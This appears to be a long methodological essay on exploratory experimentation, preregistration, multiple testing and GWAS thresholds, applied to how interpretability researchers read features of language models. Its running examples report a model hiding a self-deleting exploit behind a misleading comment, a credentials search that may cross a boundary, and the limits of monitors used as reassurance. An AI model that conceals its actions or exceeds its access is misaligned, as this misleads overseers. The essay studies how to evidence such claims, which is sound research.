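Colaço, in *Rethinking the Role of Theory in Exploratory Experimentation*, thinks that even a theory of the object under study can guide exploration. For example, neuroscientists may already have a rough model of a brain region when they stimulate it with magnetic pulses to learn more about its effects on behaviour. They use the model to decide where to aim and how to interpret the results, but they are not trying to test it. Colaço calls the assumptions they take from the model *auxiliary hypotheses*.

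The feature labels in Anthropic's steering experiments guided the choice of directions. The experiments did not test the labels, because a direction could have the same effect on behaviour under a different label.

Elliott classifies exploratory work by its aim, the role of theory in it, and the way researchers vary conditions. His example is research on whether manufactured nanoparticles, which are extremely small, are poisonous. Toxicologists had long found that harm increases roughly with the mass of the dose, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do as much harm or more if its total surface area is larger. An expert group therefore tried to find out which properties predict harm. It recommended measuring more than a dozen, including size, shape and surface charge, and looking for effects in many kinds of tissue.

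Researchers also have to judge whether they have described a phenomenon well enough for their purposes, a problem that Colaço (2020) discusses in *Recharacterizing Scientific Phenomena*. Theories are supposed to explain phenomena, so a poor description can lead researchers to look for the wrong explanation. For example, if the model in the credentials search didn't recognise that it was crossing a boundary, there was no failure of restraint to explain.

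### Does exploration justify anything?

In 2016 the philosopher Jutta Schickore objected that this literature describes what experimenters do without showing how it produces knowledge. A follower of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute theories, could accept the whole Ampère story and still deny that the exploration justified anything. On this view, varying the arrangements helped Ampère arrive at concepts, but only later tests of theories containing those concepts would count as evidence. Schickore also thinks Steinle and Burian describe quite different things. Steinle's explorers vary conditions to form concepts, whereas Burian's use several techniques because they can't fully trust any one of them.

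Steinle argues that theories can't be tested until there are stable concepts in which to state them, and that the distinction between discovery and justification is of little use for studying how such concepts arise. Beauchemin and Staley, in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, agree about the distinction but think Steinle doesn't explain what entitles anyone to rely on the resulting concepts. He says that concepts undergo "formation, stabilization, and sedimentation", which are metaphors.

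One account rejects the idea that exploratory experiments are a special kind of experiment. Physicists searching for a particle that a theory predicts use nearly the same procedures as physicists searching for anything unexpected, as some do at the ATLAS experiment. Both groups vary conditions, estimate uncertainties and use theory. They differ in their aim, and therefore in the mistake they most want to avoid. Physicists searching for a specific particle have to guard closely against a false discovery, while those running an open search put more weight on not missing something real and accept a looser standard for what they report.

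Beauchemin and Staley argue that researchers justify a result by using their instruments and also criticising that use, asking whether each tool and step was good enough for its purpose. The criticism has to fit the aim, so after an open search, researchers must be able to argue that they would have found something new in the region they examined if it had been there. Burian's cross-checking is part of the criticism, while Steinle's variation is mostly part of the use of instruments, so the two accounts complement each other.

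According to this reply, exploratory work can meet a demanding standard, but different uses need different standards. Anthropic's monitoring pipeline could tolerate false alarms because people read the worst transcripts. But anyone using a clean result as reassurance would need to argue that the pipeline could have found the problem.

A Popperian could still reply that all the justification in these examples comes from testing. On this view, Ampère's rule deserved belief because it could have failed when he moved a needle from above the wire to below it, and it did not. This seems right, but anyone who accepts it has granted most of what Steinle needs, because exploration can then include many small tests of low-level claims even when nobody is testing a theory. The old division then gives no reason to treat every result of exploration as a mere idea. How much support a claim has depends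 on what the researchers varied and whether the claim could have failed.

### Standards for exploring

Many researchers outside philosophy use a simpler notion of exploration. They take it to mean analysing data without having specified the hypothesis beforehand. This notion became common in metascience, the study of how research is done, after psychologists found that they could not replicate many published results. Feest and Devezer trace it to a 2012 paper by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, who call statistics from such analyses "wonky" but say researchers may report them if they label them exploratory.

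Feest and Devezer object that this notion provides no way to tell good exploration from bad. It permits researchers to pick out a striking pattern and ignore the rest, as long as they label the work exploratory. The statistician John Tukey, who developed exploratory data analysis decades earlier, wanted analysts to examine the data thoroughly and to describe ordinary and negative patterns as well as surprising ones. Feest and Devezer add that exploratory research needs a plan and reliable equipment, as an Arctic expedition does.

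They also object that the thin notion begins too late, with data that already exist. Ampère's most important decisions were about what to connect and where to put the needle. Researchers who treat exploration only as a way of analysing data are likely to neglect whether anyone collected the right data.

Some philosophers of science hold that exploratory research has two essential features. Researchers systematically vary the conditions of an experiment or a model, and they don't yet know how well their existing concepts apply. They may begin with a theory or a definite question, and the work usually extends over many studies. A single paper will rarely meet this standard, but the standard is useful for judging interpretability research, where "exploratory" can describe anything from a long series of controlled interventions to a few hours spent reading feature labels.

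### Systematic exploration and browsing in interpretability

By this standard, the reading of the concealment feature at the exploit line is browsing. Researchers interpreted one transcript without varying anything in it.

They could turn the same observation into systematic exploration by changing one part of the transcript at a time. Suppose a sceptic proposes that the feature responds to code that deletes itself, whether or not anyone is hiding anything. In the original transcript, the model's code did delete itself, and the comment gave a misleading reason, so both descriptions fit. The researchers could write other versions in which the two come apart:

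| Version of the transcript | If the feature tracks concealment | If it tracks self-deleting code |
|---|---|---|
| Original exploit | Active | Active |
| Authorised clean-up script that deletes itself, with an honest comment | Inactive | Active |
| Exploit that stays in the file, with a misleading comment | Active | Inactive |
| Ordinary edit with an honest comment | Inactive | Inactive |

The second and third versions serve the same purpose as joining the ends of Ampère's battery, which raised the current while lowering the tension. Running many examples of each, in several programming languages and with the comments reworded, would show whether there is a stable rule. The researchers might also find that neither description fits. If, for example, the feature is active only when the code deletes itself *and* the user hasn't asked for this, they would need a new concept to describe it.

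Some of Anthropic's work comes close to this. Anthropic varied the sign, strength and setting of the steering in its study of the "unsafe and risky code" feature, then revised its idea of what the feature does. This follows Steinle's guidelines on varying conditions, looking for rules and changing concepts. Researchers could test which conditions the effect requires by steering with other negative directions at the same strengths and checking whether refusals rise in the same way.

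The later study of grader awareness also largely qualifies. Anthropic sampled tokens at random, so it could not simply choose the most striking passages, and it compared different training environments and stages of training. It also checked the NLA against probes, much as Brachet checked one technique against another. The SAEs did not find the same thing, and this kind of cross-checking should lead researchers to investigate the disagreement.

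Other findings remain closer to browsing. The "guilt and shame" reading came from a single episode, and the readings of the credentials search lack a comparison case. Anthropic's AI investigator covered more transcripts, but that is different from varying the conditions within them. Browsing is a good way to find episodes worth studying, but it becomes a problem when a developer uses those episodes as though someone had already studied them.

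Even the best systematic exploration leaves a feature's verbal label uncertain. Ampère was wrong about what a current is, but his rule worked because its users only needed to know which way the needle would turn. A rule may likewise be enough for a developer who wants to predict when a feature will be active. But a safety argument often depends on the label itself, and two labels can fit every transcript researchers have tried. Ruling out the self-deletion reading would make "concealment" more credible, but it would not rule out a reading nobody had thought of.

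Feature labels also tend to come too early. The scientists Steinle studied formed new concepts during their experiments because the old ones didn't fit. An SAE feature usually has a label in familiar words before the experiments begin. Researchers who start with a concept such as "guilt" may not notice that the network's own categories are different.

A stable rule may also fail outside the conditions in which researchers found it. Toxicologists had good reason to measure doses by mass until they began to study particles small enough for surface area to matter more. Interpretability researchers should expect such failures more often than Ampère did, because further training can change what a feature does. Before relying on a rule found in an early version of a model, they would need to repeat the variations on the released version, using the kinds of tasks its users give it.

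## Does it matter whether the hypothesis came before the data?

Psychologists who advocate preregistration separate exploratory from confirmatory work by whether the hypothesis came before the data, and by this rule the concealment feature in the exploit transcript is only a lead. Critics reply that support depends on the relation between the hypothesis and the data, regardless of which came first.

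### Forking paths

The case for the rule starts from the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if only chance is at work. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. But this probability depends on what they would have done with other data. If a different data set would have led them to run a different test, they had more than one way to get a significant result.

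Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, distinguish four ways of getting a test result T from data y:

- Researchers run the one obvious test, T(y).
- Before seeing the data, they choose one analysis φ out of many possible ones, and report T(y; φ).
- They run a single analysis, but would have run a different one on different data: T(y; φ(y)).
- They run many analyses and report the best one.

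People call the last of these "fishing" or "p-hacking". Gelman and Loken doubt that researchers regularly do it. They think the usual problem is that researchers run a single analysis but choose it in light of the data. Researchers can easily miss this in their own work, because they ran only one test and each choice seemed to follow from their theory.

One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a psychology paper by Beall and Tracy, which reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. The data came from 100 online volunteers and 24 students. Beall and Tracy combined red with pink, but a difference in either colour alone would have suited their theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Beall and Tracy replied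 that they set out to test one specific hypothesis. Gelman and Loken believe them, but point out that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones.

The same thing can happen when a researcher reads features. A feature for deception, guilt, evasion or fear of being caught would have fitted the claim that the model was hiding its exploit just as well as the concealment feature did. So would a concealment feature that was active on the misleading comment instead of the exploit line. A researcher who looked once and saw the concealment feature didn't search for a result that fit, but might have reported any of these others if it had appeared instead.

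The social psychologist Norbert Kerr coined the term "HARKing", for *hypothesising after the results are known*. It usually means presenting a hypothesis found in the data as though the researchers had started with it. Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Means to valuable exploration*, object to HARKing only when it is hidden. They regard open HARKing as a way of generating hypotheses.

In *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*, Wagenmakers and colleagues argued that psychologists almost never commit themselves to an analysis before seeing the data, and proposed preregistration as the remedy. Brian Nosek, another leading advocate, separates predictions from "postdictions", explanations that researchers arrive at after seeing the data. Nosek and two colleagues found a large and significant relationship between political attitudes and a perceptual judgement. Before publishing,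 they repeated the study on a large new sample with a fixed protocol. The second study found no significant effect (p = 0.59), although the first result implied a chance of over 99 percent of finding it again.

Gelman and Loken don't recommend preregistering every study. They write that they could never have come up with their own most important hypotheses in advance, and that it would mean little to preregister an analysis of election data they already know well. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest pairing each exploratory study with a preregistered replication. Language model transcripts are usually easy to generate, so interpretability researchers are better placed to do this than political scientists, who can't produce new wars or financial crises to study.

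### Screening 100,000 features

A calculation shows how much a fresh test can add. Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, 50 of which track some property, such as concealment. Researchers test every feature on a set of labelled transcripts. A feature that tracks the property has an 80 percent chance of passing (the test's power), and one that doesn't has a 1 percent chance (the false-positive rate). The researchers then retest the features that passed, using new transcripts, with the same power and false-positive rate.

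| | Features tested | Real ones that pass | False ones that pass | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 100,000 | 40 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| Fresh test of those that passed | about 1,040 | 32 | 10 | 76% |

The fresh test is no more accurate than the screen, but it gives a better result because about 1 in 26 of the features entering it are real, compared with 1 in 2,000 at the start. The two rounds together also miss 18 of the 50 real features. That matters little to someone who wants a few good features to study, but more to someone who builds a monitor from the features that pass and takes the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

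The 76 percent assumes that errors in the two rounds are independent, so that a false feature that passed the screen has the same 1 percent chance of passing the fresh test as any other false feature. That is reasonable if it passed the screen by luck. But suppose that 100 of the 1,000 false features respond to self-deleting code, and that the transcripts in which the model hides something are full of such code in both rounds. If those 100 features pass again 80 percent of the time, 80 of them survive, along with 9 of the other 900. Only 32 of the 121 survivors are then real, or 26 percent. The researchers would need transcripts in which the model hides something without self-deleting code, and others in which such code appears but the model hides nothing. More transcripts of the same kind would not help.

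Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects to calculations of this kind in *Glymour at the PSA* (2016), partly because the two hypotheses don't exhaust the possibilities. This applies to features, many of which would be neither real nor false in the table's sense. A feature might be active when the model conceals something and also when it writes about spies. Nobody knows how many features track concealment either, so the table is an illustration and does not estimate the reliability of any actual search.

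Rubin (2017) argues that the relevant error rate depends on how many tests researchers run on the *same* hypothesis, not on how many hypotheses they test. The screen tests a separate hypothesis for each feature, so on his view the error rate is 1 percent however many features there are. This is correct for any one false feature, but someone with a list of 1,040 hits wants to know how many are real, which is a different quantity.

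Writing the hypothesis down before the test doesn't change the calculation. If a researcher picked one feature at random, wrote down its number and then tested it, a pass would leave it with the same 4 percent chance of being real. If earlier evidence had already given the feature a 50 percent chance of being real, a pass would raise that to about 99 percent.

### Likelihoods, corrections and theories

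Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and update them on evidence, use this as an argument against the rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, they calculate

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

The ratio on the right measures how strongly the evidence supports the hypothesis. For a feature that passes the test above, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.01, or 80. If the odds start at about 1 to 2,000, one pass raises them to 1 to 25 and a second raises them to 3.2 to 1, which is the 76 percent in the table.

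However, E has to include how the researcher came to report the result. Gelman and Loken illustrate this with an experiment by Daryl Bem, in which students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1 percent of the time. If every success rate had been equally likely beforehand, the data would make it over 99 percent probable that the true rate was above one half. Gelman and Loken reject that assumption because precognition has no record of success. They add that a Bayesian should use all the data, not just the comparison Bem highlighted.

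This makes a large difference for the concealment feature. Suppose the feature is active in 80 percent of transcripts where the model hides something and in 1 percent of innocent ones. If the researcher was watching only that feature, the likelihood ratio is 80. But suppose the researcher would have reported any of 100 suspicious-sounding features, each active in 1 percent of innocent transcripts. If they fire independently, at least one will be active in 63 percent of innocent transcripts. The evidence is then only that some suspicious feature was active, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence.

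Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) make a statistical argument against the rule in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*. They reject the idea that researchers may use data only once, arguing that a test is valid if its error rate accounts for whatever the researchers did with the data beforehand. For example, researchers might look at two sample averages and then test whether the group with the higher average really has the higher mean. With the usual cutoff for a 5 percent test, 1.64 standard errors, they would wrongly find a difference 10 percent of the time when there is none. Raising the cutoff to 1.96 brings the error rate back to 5 percent.

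In simulations with a million replications, Devezer and colleagues chose the direction of the test after seeing the data. The error rates were correct when they adjusted for that choice, but doubled when they didn't. Tests that followed a fixed plan exactly also had incorrect error rates if the plan assumed a bell-shaped distribution and the data had a different one. Devezer and colleagues conclude that preregistration is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid statistics.

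Correcting for a hypothesis chosen after seeing the data requires knowing the rule by which the data influenced the choice. A screen of 100,000 features has such a rule, so researchers could use a threshold that a false feature passes only once in two million tries, which would keep the chance of any false hit at or below 5 percent. A researcher who scrolls through a transcript until something catches their eye has no such rule, so nobody can calculate the correction. Gelman and Loken are mainly worried about cases like this. One could estimate how often this method goes wrong by giving the same researcher an unlabeled mix of transcripts with and without misbehavior.

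In *Is preregistration worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues argue that how much we can learn from a test depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it. If the match is poor, better statistics won't help much, and they see little reason to expect preregistration to lead researchers to better theories. Szollosi and Donkin repeated the argument at a conference in 2024.

Suppose that in the planned test on 200 transcripts, the feature passes its threshold in 85 of the 100 where the model hides a change and in 3 of the other 100, so the prediction succeeds. The researchers would then know that the feature predicts hiding in transcripts like these. They still wouldn't know whether the model represents its action *as* hiding, because they have no theory of how representing an action as hiding would differ from, say, representing it as forbidden, and preregistration cannot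 supply one.

Another paper by Szollosi and Donkin (abstract in FORRT's *Confirmatory Research*, a collection for teaching open science) argues that good theories are hard to vary. Feature labels often don't meet this standard, because it is very easy to change them to fit a new result. If the concealment feature turned out to be active during an honest clean-up, a researcher could relabel it "tidying away" and keep the rest of the explanation.

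### When an unplanned test is better

Rubin and Donkin (2022), in *Exploratory hypothesis tests can be more compelling than confirmatory hypothesis tests*, accept that a result cannot support a hypothesis if the reasoning for that hypothesis already relies on the result. They call a result "use novel" if the reasoning does not rely on it. But they think anyone can check for circularity by reading the reasoning, without knowing when the researchers came up with the hypothesis.

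In one example, a researcher plans to compare the self-esteem of men and women using a five-question scale. After collecting the data, the researcher finds that one question was badly worded and that its answers don't fit with the others. Dropping it is an unplanned decision based on the data, but the four-question comparison is better than the planned one. The decision was based on how well the questions agreed with each other, which is separate from how men and women differed.

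Similarly, the researchers running the test on 200 transcripts might discover that in 20 of the supposed hiding transcripts the model had openly told the user about the change. Leaving those out would improve the test, provided the researchers found the mistakes by reading the transcripts without knowing how active the feature was in each.

Rubin and Donkin also argue that researchers who publicly commit themselves to a prediction may become attached to it, or even fake data to save it. They add that readers may credit a theory for a lucky guess, and that unplanned tests can reveal a better explanation that nobody had considered. They admit that their evidence for the effects of commitment comes from people in general and not from scientists, and they claim only that exploratory tests are sometimes more compelling than confirmatory ones.

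Rubin and Donkin's position is less convincing for a result that inspired the hypothesis. They hold that such a result can still support the hypothesis if researchers can derive the hypothesis from independent theory and evidence. Researchers could derive the concealment reading from the premises that the model learned from human writing and that people who break rules often hide it, so a concealment feature should be active when the model breaks a rule. However, they could have derived guilt, fear or satisfaction at a clever solution equally well. Although none of these derivations would be circular, a reader of the published one would not learn how many others were available. Rubin and Donkin expect readers to mark down explanations with weak premises, but the premises behind different feature labels are often about equally weak.

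### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers have argued about a more general version of this question since the nineteenth century. A theory *predicts* a result if someone derives the result from it before knowing the outcome, and *accommodates* a result if someone builds the theory to fit it. Predictivists hold that successful prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does. John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes disagreed with this view. Keynes wrote that if a prediction is a "mere guess", the "lucky fact" that it came first adds nothing to its value.

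John Worrall, a philosopher of science, argues that whether a result supports a theory depends on how researchers used it. If they used it to fix some open part of the theory, it cannot also support that choice. But if the completed theory predicts a different result, that result can support the theory even if it was already in the same data. Adjusting a theory to fit an awkward result is "progressive" if it leads to such further predictions, and "degenerative" if it only absorbs the result.

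In the exploit transcript, the researcher chose the label "concealment" because the feature was active at the exploit line. If the label is right, the feature should also be active at the misleading comment and inactive while the model reads files for ordinary reasons. Those activations were already on the researcher's screen, but on Worrall's view they can still count as evidence for the label as long as it did not depend on them. This test is fair in principle, but it would be hard to establish that a researcher who had seen the whole transcript based the label on one line of it.

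Another reason to prefer prediction is that it guards against *overfitting*, which means fitting a hypothesis to accidents of the data. From 30 transcripts, researchers can arrive at a description such as "active when the model hides a change, except in test files, unless the user is away". It may fit all 30 and fail on the next 10. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober connect the value of prediction with this danger, because researchers can't tailor a hypothesis to data they haven't seen. If this is why prediction matters, the hypothesis's date matters only as a sign of how likely it is to be overfitted. A simple hypothesis that fits a lot of old data may be in less danger of overfitting than a complicated one that predicted a single new result.

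### Severe tests

Mayo and the psychologist Daniël Lakens take a middle position. They ask whether a claim has passed a *severe test*, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. A severe test can come before or after someone proposes the claim. But choosing an analysis to suit the data usually makes a test less severe, because it gives a false claim more ways to pass.

Reading the exploit transcript was not a severe test. The researcher had 100 suspicious-sounding features to choose from and would have found something in 63 percent of innocent transcripts, so a false claim would have failed only 37 percent of the time.

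The screen seems to test each feature severely, since any one false feature had a 99 percent chance of failing. But reporting whatever passes would have produced about 1,000 hits even if no feature tracked concealment. Höfler and colleagues explain this by distinguishing local from global claims. A local claim concerns one tested relationship, while a global claim is that at least one of the tested relationships exists. They warn that researchers easily slide from one to the other during an analysis. "This SAE contains features for concealment" is a global claim, which the screen hardly tests.

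Retesting a feature on fresh transcripts is a severe test of whether it passed by luck, but not of whether it tracks concealment or self-deletion if the two always occur together. Höfler and colleagues similarly point out that Mayo's severity calculations deal with random error, not bias. The experiment described earlier, with an honest script that deletes itself and a dishonest one that stays in the file, would be a more severe test of which one the feature tracks, even if nobody had preregistered it.

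On this view, preregistration serves only to let other people judge how severe a test was. If a developer publishes a result from the four versions of the transcript, readers cannot tell whether it tried one set of prompts or twenty. A dated plan would settle that, as long as the developer also reports every plan it registered. The plan must also specify the analysis. Alison Ledgerwood, in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that recording a prediction and recording an analysis plan do different things. A developer who writes down only that "the feature will be active when the model hides a change" can still choose the threshold, and whether to use the feature's peak or its average, after seeing the numbers.

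Höfler and colleagues propose treating every analysis without a proper preregistration as exploratory. They acknowledge that this will be unfair to some careful researchers, but think exaggerated evidence has harmed psychology enough to justify it. In a 2025 lecture on *Preregistration*, Lakens quotes a complaint that most criticisms of the practice are "half-baked" and have already been fully answered. That complaint is too harsh on Devezer and colleagues, whose statistical point is sound. Their point helps researchers who can state how they chose their analysis, but outsiders often have to judge work by people who can't or won't.

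Whether the hypothesis came before the data matters much more to an outsider than to an ideal reasoner who knows everything the researchers did and would have done. Safety arguments are mostly for outsiders, and the developer usually has an interest in the outcome. Outsiders can reasonably ask for a dated plan, but they should not assume that a test was good because it had one.

### What preregistration has changed

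Most of the evidence on preregistration comes from psychology. The largest differences appear with *registered reports*, where a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the results whatever they are. Scheel and colleagues (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary papers.

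It is hard to believe that psychologists are right 96 percent of the time, so the comparison is good evidence of a problem in the ordinary literature. But it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from choosing hypotheses after seeing the data, because registered reports also prevent journals from rejecting negative results and authors from leaving them unpublished. Researchers may also choose this format for more doubtful hypotheses, including earlier findings they want to check.

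The results for ordinary preregistration, without a promise to publish, are less clear:

- Schäfer and Schwarz (2019) found positive results in 64 percent of preregistered publications and 79 percent of others. The median effect size was 0.16 in the preregistered ones and 0.36 in the others.
- Toth and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 48 percent of preregistered studies and 66 percent of others.
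- Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 related studies that were not preregistered. Contrary to their own expectations, they did not find a lower share of positive results in the preregistered group.

None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to preregister, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Van den Akker and colleagues at least compared related studies, which makes their result hard to dismiss. Preregistration may have little effect when researchers write vague plans or depart from them. Devezer and colleagues cite a check of 16 papers with public plans, all from the journal *Psychological Science*, which found that the researchers often deviated from those plans. Researchers can also register several plans and mention only the successful one, or register a plan after seeing the results.

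For a while, the most encouraging evidence for preregistration was a 2023 study by Protzko and colleagues. Several laboratories made 16 new discoveries, using preregistration and other recommended practices, and then tried to replicate them. *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* cites the study's 86 percent replication rate as evidence that such practices can drastically increase replication. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the study in 2024. Its concerns included that the paper misstated which hypotheses the project was designed to test and wrongly said that the analyses behind its main claim were preregistered. Even without these faults, the study could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because it used several practices at once and had no comparison group.

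The retraction also shows how a dated plan lets critics compare published claims with what the team had planned. Without the team's records, the discrepancy would have been much harder to find.

Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, surveyed 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered their own work. Most of the experiences and expectations they reported were positive, and respondents thought preregistration improved their projects but also added work. These are opinions, mostly from people who chose to preregister, so they are weak evidence about the quality of the results. Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, accepts that preregistration makes p-hacking harder and somewhat reduces publication bias, but objects that it doesn't change scientists' incentives.

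### Preregistration in language research

Researchers in language technology took up this debate a few years before developers began publishing long accounts of their models' internals. In *Preregistering NLP research*, Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found only four that mentioned preregistration. They proposed a list of questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, covering the hypotheses, model settings, data, measure of success and analysis.

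They also wrote questions for error analysis, in which people read a system's output and sort its mistakes. This is close to what interpretability researchers do when they read features or NLA explanations. Researchers would state what kinds of errors they expect, how they will choose which outputs to read, how many judges will read them, and whether the categories are fixed. Interpretability researchers with such a plan could still find something unexpected, but readers would know how they chose the transcripts and what they had expected to see.

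*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) replied with a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic mentions a study of how a language model transfers what it has learned from one language to another, in which the researchers could hardly have known in advance which differences between languages would matter. The sceptic also points out that NLP researchers reuse the same data sets. Requiring them to register before anyone collects the data would allow only one preregistered study per data set, while letting them register later would allow them to look at part of the data first and register only the hypothesis that seems likely to succeed.

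The sceptic also argues that negative results are harder to establish than positive ones. Researchers need only one setting where a technique helps to show that it can, but they would have to try every reasonable setting to show that it doesn't. Preregistration doesn't make this any easier. Searches of a model's internals have the same problem, because one good example can establish that a feature responds to concealment, but no single search can establish that the model has no representation of concealment.

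Søgaard and colleagues propose preregistration only where society can tolerate little risk, as with systems that support medical or legal decisions. Reviewers could reject a confirmatory paper in such an area if it was not preregistered. Authors could still publish exploratory work there if they labelled it clearly. Søgaard and colleagues think the field can tolerate mistakes elsewhere, because its experiments are mostly open and others can quickly correct errors.

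The proposals seem to have had little effect on practice so far. Søgaard and colleagues noted in 2023 that workshops on preregistration at two large conferences, in 2019 and 2021, had apparently not changed what researchers did. New proposals continue to appear, including Vaccaro's in 2026 for experiments with AI agents.

The argument that mistakes do little harm applies poorly to a developer's findings about its own unreleased model. Outsiders usually cannot run the same SAE or NLA on the same early version, so they cannot quickly correct an error, and a false reassurance may affect the decision to release. By the standard that Søgaard and colleagues propose, a developer should preregister the test if it wants to present such a finding as confirmation. It could still read transcripts without a plan if it labelled its findings as exploratory.

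## How have other sciences let searches without a hypothesis support claims?

In the mid-2000s, geneticists studying common diseases moved from testing genes one at a time, each chosen in advance for a biological reason, to searching the whole genome without a hypothesis about any particular part of it. This was nearly the opposite of the change that advocates of preregistration want in psychology, where researchers would fix their hypotheses before seeing the data. The geneticists' results became much more reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that exploration can only supply leads.

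### Genes chosen in advance

In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene because they have a theory about what it does, then check whether one version of it is more common in people with a disease. The favourite candidate for depression was the serotonin transporter gene. A famous 2003 study by Caspi and colleagues reported that stressful events were more strongly linked to depression in people who carried a short version of a stretch of DNA in this gene. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression by 2013, with few robust findings.

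*Genetics in psychiatry* describes an early warning sign, a 2002 survey of 166 reported gene-disease associations that researchers had studied at least three times. Only six replicated consistently. Some of the others were true, since a later analysis pooled the follow-up studies for 25 associations and found support for eight, mostly with small effects.

*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border et al., 2019) tested the 18 most studied candidate genes for depression in a preregistered analysis of data on 621,214 people. An earlier review of studies that combined genes with life events had found a median sample of 345. Border and colleagues looked at several measures of depression and several kinds of hardship. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66 percent, but they found no sign that any of the candidate variants changed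 its effect. One variant passed their threshold for a direct effect, but the effect was so small that detecting it reliably would take over 100,000 people. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were.

The last result explains why choosing a hypothesis in advance helped so little. In the feature-screening calculation, a pass meant much more for a feature that earlier evidence had already made likely. Biological theory was supposed to provide similar support for candidate genes, but the genes it picked were apparently no more likely to matter than random ones. Small samples and selective publication made the published findings even less reliable. In the review that Border and colleagues cite, 96 percent of new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27 percent of replication attempts.

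### Searching the whole genome

A *genome-wide association study* (GWAS) tests common variants across all of a person's DNA. Most are places where people differ by a single chemical letter. For each variant j, researchers fit a model such as

trait = background factors + θⱼ × (copies of one version of variant j) + error

and test whether θⱼ is zero. The background factors include age, sex and ancestry. The researchers need no theory about any variant, but they do need a rule for deciding which of the many results to believe. With a million independent tests and the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, they could expect about 50,000 hits by chance.

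People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so there are fewer independent tests than variants. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives a simple version of the calculation. In people of European descent, testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 6,000 such stretches, so there are about 900,000 tests, or roughly a million. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits this threshold to Risch and Merikangas, and other groups later arrived at nearly the same figure by different methods. If no variant had any effect, a whole study using this threshold would have at most about a 5 percent chance of reporting any.

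Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, checked how well the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold had worked. They compared early studies with much larger, later ones, which they treated as an approximation of the truth. An early study of height, with 133,653 people, had found 157 regions of the genome at that threshold, and the later study of nearly 700,000 people supported all 157. This comparison somewhat favors the threshold, because the later study included the people from the early one. But they also ran simulations in which they knew the right answer, and fewer than 1 percent of the regions found for height in those simulations were false.

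This is strong evidence against the "only a lead" view. Most of these 157 GWAS findings would have deserved belief before anyone ran a second study, even though nobody had predicted any particular one. They were credible because the researchers knew how many tests they had run and set the significance threshold to match.

With the strict threshold, the early study found only about one in seven of the roughly 1,100 regions that the later study associated with height. Loosening the threshold tenfold would have added 60 true regions and one false one. In a study of "bad" (LDL) cholesterol with only 19,840 people, the same change added two true regions and three false ones. Chen and colleagues recommend the strict threshold when each follow-up is expensive, as when researchers breed animals to study a variant, and a looser one when a few false leads do little harm.

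### Why geneticists still want a second sample

The threshold deals with chance, but a GWAS can also produce false links for other reasons. *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*, the 2007 report of a working group convened by two US research institutes, warns that extremely small p-values can come from laboratory errors that affect patients and healthy controls differently. Differences in ancestry can also mislead researchers. If more of the patients than the controls have ancestors from one region, any variant especially common in that region will seem to be linked to the disease. A larger study with the same imbalance would make the false link look more certain.

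The working group therefore called replication essential and set criteria for it. The second study should examine the same variant and a comparable measure of the disease in a similar population. It should include enough people to detect the effect, usually more than a simple calculation from the first study's result suggests, because first reports tend to exaggerate effects. Family studies are especially useful because comparing relatives avoids the ancestry problem.

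The requirement to test the same variant matters because researchers can otherwise seem to have replicated a finding when they haven't. Researchers studying Irish families linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia, and independent researchers in Europe then reported confirming the link. But each study's researchers identified different versions of the gene as the risky ones, so it was unclear whether they had confirmed anything. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they train a second SAE, find another feature labelled "concealment" and count it as a replication, because the two features may respond to different things.

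GWAS findings have replicated better than some geneticists expected. In 2008, *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argued that they would be very hard to replicate, as candidate-gene findings had been, even in well-designed studies. *Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* cites replication rates of 76 to 85 percent for known associations in several collections of health records. These associations had already survived some scrutiny, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for new candidate-gene findings, but the difference is large.

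A failed replication can also mislead. Border and colleagues tried to replicate the top 16 findings of an earlier GWAS of depression, and only three replicated. But the effects were so small that the researchers had expected between two and seven to replicate even if all 16 were real.

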